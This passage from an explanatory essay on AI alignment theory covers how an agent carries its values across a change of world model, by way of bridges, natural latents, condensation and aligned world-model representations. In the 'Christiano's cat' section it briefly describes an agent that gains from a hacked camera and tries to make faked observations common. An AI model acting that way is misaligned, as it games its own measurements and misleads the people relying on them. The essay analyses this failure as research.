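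The compromise wins as long as the odds are below 7 to 3, a difference of about 1.2 bits. A better compromise can win at larger differences, but it has to be worth more than 0.889 under both bridges at three bits and more than 0.999 at ten. At 40 bits it has to come within a trillionth of the best possible result. Averaging therefore helps little unless the two bridges are nearly tied. If the indirect map is thousands of bits shorter than the intended one, the average is practically identical to the indirect map.

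Leike gives a similar example with a slot machine that has 101 levers and 100 equally likely hypotheses about what they pay. Under every hypothesis the first lever pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing, so the hypotheses differ only in which lever pays 1. An agent that averages over the hypotheses, and cares enough about near-term rewards, always pulls the first lever. After 100 pulls it is 1 short of the best possible total. An agent that picks a hypothesis at random and acts on it until that hypothesis fails tries about 50 levers before finding the right one, and loses about 50. It can find the right lever eventually because the wrong ones pay nothing. With bridges there may be no reward to reveal a mistake, which makes committing to one hypothesis even less attractive.

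In the corridor, stepping left is a good compromise for the agent that wants to be on old square 2 and is standing on the new middle square. Stepping left is worth 0.8 under both bridges, while staying is worth 1 under φ_L and 0 under the other bridge. An agent that averages will step left unless the odds for φ_L exceed 4 to 1, but an agent that selects φ_L because it is one bit shorter will stay.

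Averaging over bridges produces another, probabilistic bridge. The value of a new state is a weighted sum of old values, so averaging the values is the same as averaging the matrices. With even odds between φ_L and φ_R, the middle square goes half to old square 2 and half to old square 3, which is almost exactly the split that de Blanc's search found. With odds of 8 to 1, the split is 0.889 to 0.111. The reference machine now determines this split instead of which matrix the agent uses. A small change in the odds therefore makes only a small change in the values, though the agent's choice of action can still flip when two values are close.

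Averaging requires values that the agent can compare across bridges. Comparison is easier here because every bridge feeds into the agent's old utility function u, and no bridge can give a state more than u's highest value. But if u has no upper limit, the average can still depend heavily on the reference machine. Suppose the agent values the number of people, and a far-fetched bridge that is 20 bits longer than the sensible one counts a billion people in a cloud of gas. Its weight is about one in a million, yet it adds roughly 950 people to the average. A machine on which that bridge is ten bits shorter would raise its contribution to nearly a million.

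Data also don't change the relative weights of two bridges that share a world model. By contrast, when a predictor averages over hypotheses, its average moves towards the true one as evidence comes in, so the averaging is a temporary precaution. An agent that averages over the two bridges will still have odds of 2 to 1 after a trillion observations, so it will keep taking the compromise and getting 0.3 less each time than an agent that knows the right bridge. It still has a reason to ask its designers which bridge is right, since at these odds a reliable answer would raise the expected value of each such choice from 0.7 to 1.

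Averaging does not always produce a compromise between nearly tied candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a reward function and its negative can explain a person's behaviour equally well, with descriptions of nearly the same length. If the reward function R has probability p and −R has the rest, their average is (2p − 1)R. At odds of 2 to 1 in favour of R, this is R/3, which ranks every action exactly as R does, while at 2 to 1 against, it is −R/3, which reverses the ranking. An agent with odds of 1.01 to 1 therefore acts as if it were certain, and a change of machine that shifts the difference in description length by a small fraction of a bit can make it work against the person instead of serving them, unless a normative assumption about what people want rules out R or −R.

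## Can structural conditions leave only one bridge?

For some variables, structural conditions leave only one bridge, because any two models that make the same predictions must both contain those variables in some form. An agent then needs no tie-breaker, so description lengths and the reference machine don't affect its choice. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove under what conditions this happens.

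The argument starts from a point the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. Yet people understand one another, and babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. They couldn't do this if they had to search every conceivable category for the one the word refers to.

### Two conditions on a hidden variable

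Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. A model's latent is a variable that nobody observes directly and that the model uses to explain what they do observe. Alice's latent is Λᴬ, Bob's is Λᴮ, and the observables are X₁ and X₂, typically two parts of the world some distance apart in space or time. Wentworth and Lorell assume two things:

- **Agreement on observables.** Both models give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
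- **Mediation.** In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so the latent accounts for everything that links them.

Alice's latent is a *natural latent* if it also meets a redundancy condition. Each observable alone must determine its value, so that Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. By the theorem, a natural latent is a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation.

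For example, suppose each day is hot or cold with equal probability. A northern and a southern weather station both record the temperature and the local wind, and the wind at each station is a separate fair coin toss. Alice's latent is the temperature, which is natural because either record reveals it and nothing else links the two records. Bob has no concept of temperature. His model has four states, one for each possible northern record.

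| Bob's state | Northern record | Southern record | Alice's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Hot, windy | Hot, wind unknown | Hot |
| b | Hot, calm | Hot, wind unknown | Hot |
| c | Cold, windy | Cold, wind unknown | Cold |
| d | Cold, calm | Cold, wind unknown | Cold |

Such a table must exist because each of Bob's states goes with a single temperature. Suppose instead that hot and cold were equally likely in one of his states. By mediation, the two records are independent in that state, so the stations would disagree half the time, but they never do. Other odds are ruled out too, because two independent quantities that always match can't vary.

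The same reasoning also determines the bridge. We translate one of Bob's states by looking up what his model predicts for either station and reading off the temperature. Any other function would sometimes contradict the records. This procedure doesn't involve measuring program length, so agents with different reference machines arrive at the same bridge.

If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent is a function of the other, so they are isomorphic, meaning they are the same variable under different labels.

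Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition would guarantee a translation. Bob can always use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially accounts for its own link with X₂, and he can use X₂ for the same reason. A guaranteed translation must work for either choice, so each observable must determine Alice's latent on its own, which is the redundancy condition. If her latent also included the northern wind, and Bob's latent were the southern record, no bridge could recover the northern wind from Bob's states.

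### Approximate natural latents

Exact natural latents are rare. They exist only when a deterministic constraint links the observables and they are otherwise independent. The theorem therefore has an approximate version, which measures errors as entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify what is still unknown. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Bob's latent, and let ε_red be the most entropy that Alice's latent can have once we know one of the observables. Then

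H(Λᴬ given Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H is the entropy that remains in Alice's latent when we know Bob's.

Suppose the southern thermometer is wrong on one day in a hundred. The southern record then leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the temperature, and the bound on the uncertainty left by Bob's latent is 0.16 bits. If Bob's latent is the southern record, it leaves only 0.081 bits, and he gets the temperature wrong on 1 percent of days. For any yes-or-no variable, the error rate of the best guess is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so the 0.16-bit bound guarantees an error rate of at most 8 percent.

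Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the first result to within about 0.12 bits. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, for which heads and tails are about equally likely to be more common. The average error can therefore be small even when the error is large in a few cases.

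The approximation has to be of the right kind. An accompanying post, *Natural latents*, explains that an earlier version of the theory used latents related to the observables only by chance, which gave much less satisfying guarantees.

### What data contribute and what structure contributes

As data accumulate, two agents whose opinions merge come to agree on observables, which is the theorem's first assumption. The structural conditions, mediation and redundancy, then determine the translation. The agent never has to compare the odds of rival bridges, so it doesn't matter that data can't change those odds.

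The agents' forecasts never agree exactly after a finite amount of data, but a lemma in Wentworth and Lorell's appendix lets us account for the difference. Suppose Alice's forecasts for X₁ and X₂ diverge from Bob's by δ bits, and that Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly in his own model. Under Alice's forecasts, his latent then satisfies mediation to within δ bits, so the translation error is at most δ + 2ε_red. As data accumulates, the reference machine has less influence on the forecasts and so less influence on the translation.

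The choice of reference machine matters again if we replace probabilities with description lengths. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those, and the bartender brings what the customer expected. Each of them has compressed the drinks into a summary of what the drinks have in common and a separate description of each drink's details. If both summaries satisfy versions of mediation and redundancy for programs, a short program can turn either into the other. The proof assumes that the customer and the bartender use the same Turing machine. If they don't, the length of the program needed to simulate one machine on the other is added to the error.

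When each summary is a million bits long, a further 500 bits of error hardly matters. In the corridor where four squares become five, ten bits can specify any assignment of the new squares to the old ones, so with an error of 500 bits, no assignment can be ruled out. The version with probabilities is therefore more useful for choosing bridges.

### Do the things an agent values qualify?

Temperature qualifies very well as a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable portion gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed states of portions far enough apart are nearly independent. An agent that cares about heat can therefore expect any good model of the gas to contain temperature in some form. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could make their concepts last by building theories on natural latents. An agent's designers could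 define its values over natural latents for the same reason.

The corridor shows a gap in this plan. The theorem applies to models that make the same predictions, but an agent usually replaces its model because the old one predicts badly. In the old model, the number of steps to the left end and the number of steps to the right end always add up to three, so either number reveals the agent's square. In the new model they add up to four. Reading the old square off each number now gives conflicting answers:

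| New square | Old square, counting from the left end | Old square, counting from the right end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | None | 4 |

The old position no longer satisfies redundancy, so the theorem doesn't determine a bridge for it. φ_R and φ_L give the two answers for the middle square. The goal of standing at the right end survives because, in both models, two readings of the end signal taken on the same square always match. The argument for the exact case requires only that the two readings can't differ in the new model, so the models may give the signals different probabilities.

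The same limit applies to the robot whose goal was to travel at 1.2 times the speed of light. At everyday speeds the old and new theories make nearly the same predictions, and velocity and rapidity are almost equal, so either translation works. But the robot's goal involves a speed at which the old theory's predictions fail, and the theorem doesn't cover that range.

Many things that matter, such as a pain that nobody reports, may fail the redundancy condition because they leave a trace in only one place. Others leave no trace in the chosen observables. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't reveal the sign of a person's reward function, so that sign is not a natural latent over the person's behaviour. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* makes a related guess that the most natural abstraction near human values is probably something like a minimal latent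 of the values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue, rather than those values themselves.

Christiano's cat shows what can go wrong when a variable meets the conditions only approximately. Keep the earlier probabilities, with a hack in one case in a thousand, and suppose there are two cameras that the hack always fools together. We can compare two candidate latents, "there is a cat" and "the cameras show a cat":

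| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cat | 0.011 bits | 0.010 bits |
| The cameras show a cat | 0 | 0 |

Both candidates are excellent by ordinary standards, but the exact natural latent is the one that counts a faked cat as a cat. The theorem correctly implies that the two are nearly isomorphic, since they differ only when the camera is hacked, which is one case in a thousand. But the errors are averages weighted by how often each case occurs now, and an agent that gains from a hacked camera will try to make that case common.

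Replacing the second camera with a food bowl that only a real cat empties changes the comparison. Both candidates then satisfy mediation exactly, and their redundancy errors are 0.010 bits for the cat and 0.011 for the picture. The cat's advantage is too slight to rely on. The choice of observables now has some of the influence that the choice of reference machine had.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, extends this kind of result to models with many latents. The review *Condensation* explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches no more text than the answers require.

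*Elementary condensation* gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then drawn from two words on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". If each word has its own two-bit notebook, the clerk has to read four bits to answer a question about the first two words. Those words contain only three bits of information, but the clerk reads the topic twice. A better arrangement puts the topic in a one-bit notebook tagged with all three words, and adds a one-bit notebook for each word. The clerk then reads exactly as many bits as the answer contains for every question, which makes this a perfect condensation.

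Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same data correspond to each other. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* describes the exact result and shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of it. For any set of tags, the notebooks in one condensation whose tags include the whole set together determine the notebook with exactly those tags in the other.

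Individual notebooks don't have to match. Suppose Alice's notebook for the first word records whether the word comes first or second in its topic's list, and Bob's does the same but with the tools listed in reverse order. Alice's bit alone gives no information about Bob's, but once we know the topic, each bit determines the other. A bridge between the two schemes therefore needs both the topic and the bit.

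For imperfect condensations the correspondence is looser. According to *Research directions in condensation*, latents match one to one, up to small errors, if they contribute to sufficiently different sets of observations. Without that condition, a small set of latents in one model still determines each latent in the other.

A random walk illustrates the looser kind of match. Suppose one agent summarises a walk of 100 steps by its position after step 50, and another by its positions after steps 45 and 55. We can estimate the first agent's number from the second agent's two numbers with a typical error of about 1.6 steps, whereas a typical walk is about 7 steps from its start after step 50. The estimate is accurate enough for a value that depends on roughly where the walk is, but not for one that depends on the exact position at step 50.

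Condensation is a promising way to reduce the number of possible bridges, but it has two limits. According to the review, some data have no good condensation, not even an approximate one. The theory also needs a starting point that both agents share. *Condensation and relevance* observes that condensation and natural latents both assume agreement on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derive shared abstract concepts from that agreement.

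The review suggests treating the given variables as questions that interest us. People with different interests could then form different concepts, and more data would not make those concepts converge. *Elementary condensation* treats each word position as a given variable and notes that using phrases or sections of a document would change what the concepts are about. It computed condensation scores for features of small language models, but it did not test whether two well-scoring representations agree.

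### World models trained apart

An experiment on image models suggests that separately trained models may be easier to translate between than we would expect from the theorems alone. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of world models on different views of the same scenes. The models shared no parameters and had no contact during training. Each encodes an image as a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and learns to predict the vector for one part of its input from the vector for another part.

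After training, Zhang and colleagues looked for a matrix W that turns the first model's vectors into the second's:

z₂ ≈ W z₁.

They fitted W to pairs of images showing the same state from the two viewpoints. On pairs not used for fitting, they measured how much of the variation in the second model's vectors W could predict from the first's, and how well W preserved distances and nearest neighbours. They found an approximately linear relation on two image collections, smallNORB and nuScenes, even when the two views shared almost no pixels. On a third, ImageNet, models trained this way were much easier to align than models trained to reconstruct images or to tell them apart.

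A map of this kind can transfer values from old vectors to new ones. If a linear classifier or utility function assigns a·z₁ to the old vector z₁, it assigns a·W⁻¹z₂ to the new vector z₂. This is de Blanc's composition u∘φ, with W⁻¹ as the bridge φ.

The training objective doesn't determine W. If an encoder f and a predictor p make no errors, we can multiply every vector by an invertible matrix A, replace p(z) with A p(A⁻¹z), and still have no errors. Zhang and colleagues use this freedom to explain why separately trained models differ by a linear map. This explanation is incomplete because the same substitution works for any invertible map, including a nonlinear one, if the predictor is flexible enough. Their further argument assumes that both models' vectors are linear functions of one shared state, which comes close to assuming the result. The linear relation is best treated as an experimental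 finding.

Fitting the map requires paired data. In one of the models that Zhang and colleagues discuss, each vector has 384 numbers, so W has 147,456 entries. Each pair of images supplies 384 equations, so determining W takes at least 384 pairs without further assumptions. An agent that replaces its own model can easily get such pairs by running both models on the same stored observations. This method involves no reference machine, but the choice to search only linear maps acts partly as a tie-breaker, since infinitely many nonlinear maps fit the same pairs.

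The pairs also can't distinguish a real cat from a hacked camera that sends the same video, because an encoder that takes only the video as input gives both scenes the same vector.

### Choosing a bridge by what is wanted

When data and structural conditions leave several bridges, designers can choose between them by saying what they want. A normative assumption is about what is worth wanting rather than what is true of the world. A meta-preference is a preference about how one's values should extend to cases they didn't cover.

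A very general requirement can sometimes leave only one bridge. De Blanc requires a bridge to depend on structure and not on labels, so it must treat the two mirror-image halves of the corridor alike. The end signals rule out old squares 1 and 4 as translations of the middle square. If the other four squares keep their translations, the only bridge that meets the requirement sends the middle square half to old square 2 and half to old square 3. This bridge can be found without a reference machine, and every reference machine allows it.

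The designers may still want something else, depending on why they gave the agent its goal. If they wanted it on old square 2 because a charger at the left end reaches only one step, the middle square should be worth nothing, as it is under φ_R, because it is two steps from that end. If they instead wanted the agent as close as possible to a hazard at the right end while staying at least two steps away, the middle square is exactly where it should be, as it is under φ_L. Both reasons led to the same goal in the old corridor, and observing the new one can't show which reason the designers had.

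Such an assumption has to supply the information that the data and the structure lack. Choosing between two tied bridges takes one bit, and choosing among 1,024 takes ten. Even if only a few bits are needed, they have to come from someone who knows what the agent is for.

The assumption also has to make sense in the new model. "Stay within one step of the left end" does, because both corridors have a left end and steps. "Don't count a faked cat as a cat" doesn't help an agent that can't yet tell which states of its new model contain fakes, since a bridge was supposed to provide that information. General requirements such as symmetry are easier to apply, but they are less informative about what anyone wants.

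If the assumption excludes φ_L outright, no reference machine can select it. But if the assumption only makes φ_L less likely, the choice of machine can outweigh it. For example, a machine on which φ_L is twenty bits shorter than its rival will still select φ_L despite a ten-bit penalty. The choice of machine can also outweigh a meta-preference for simple utility functions, like Colthurst's.

A mistaken normative assumption can last as long as an unlucky choice of machine, because observations may not reveal either. But the designers can read the assumption, argue about it and test it on cases they understand, which is much harder with a preference that comes from the design of a programming language.
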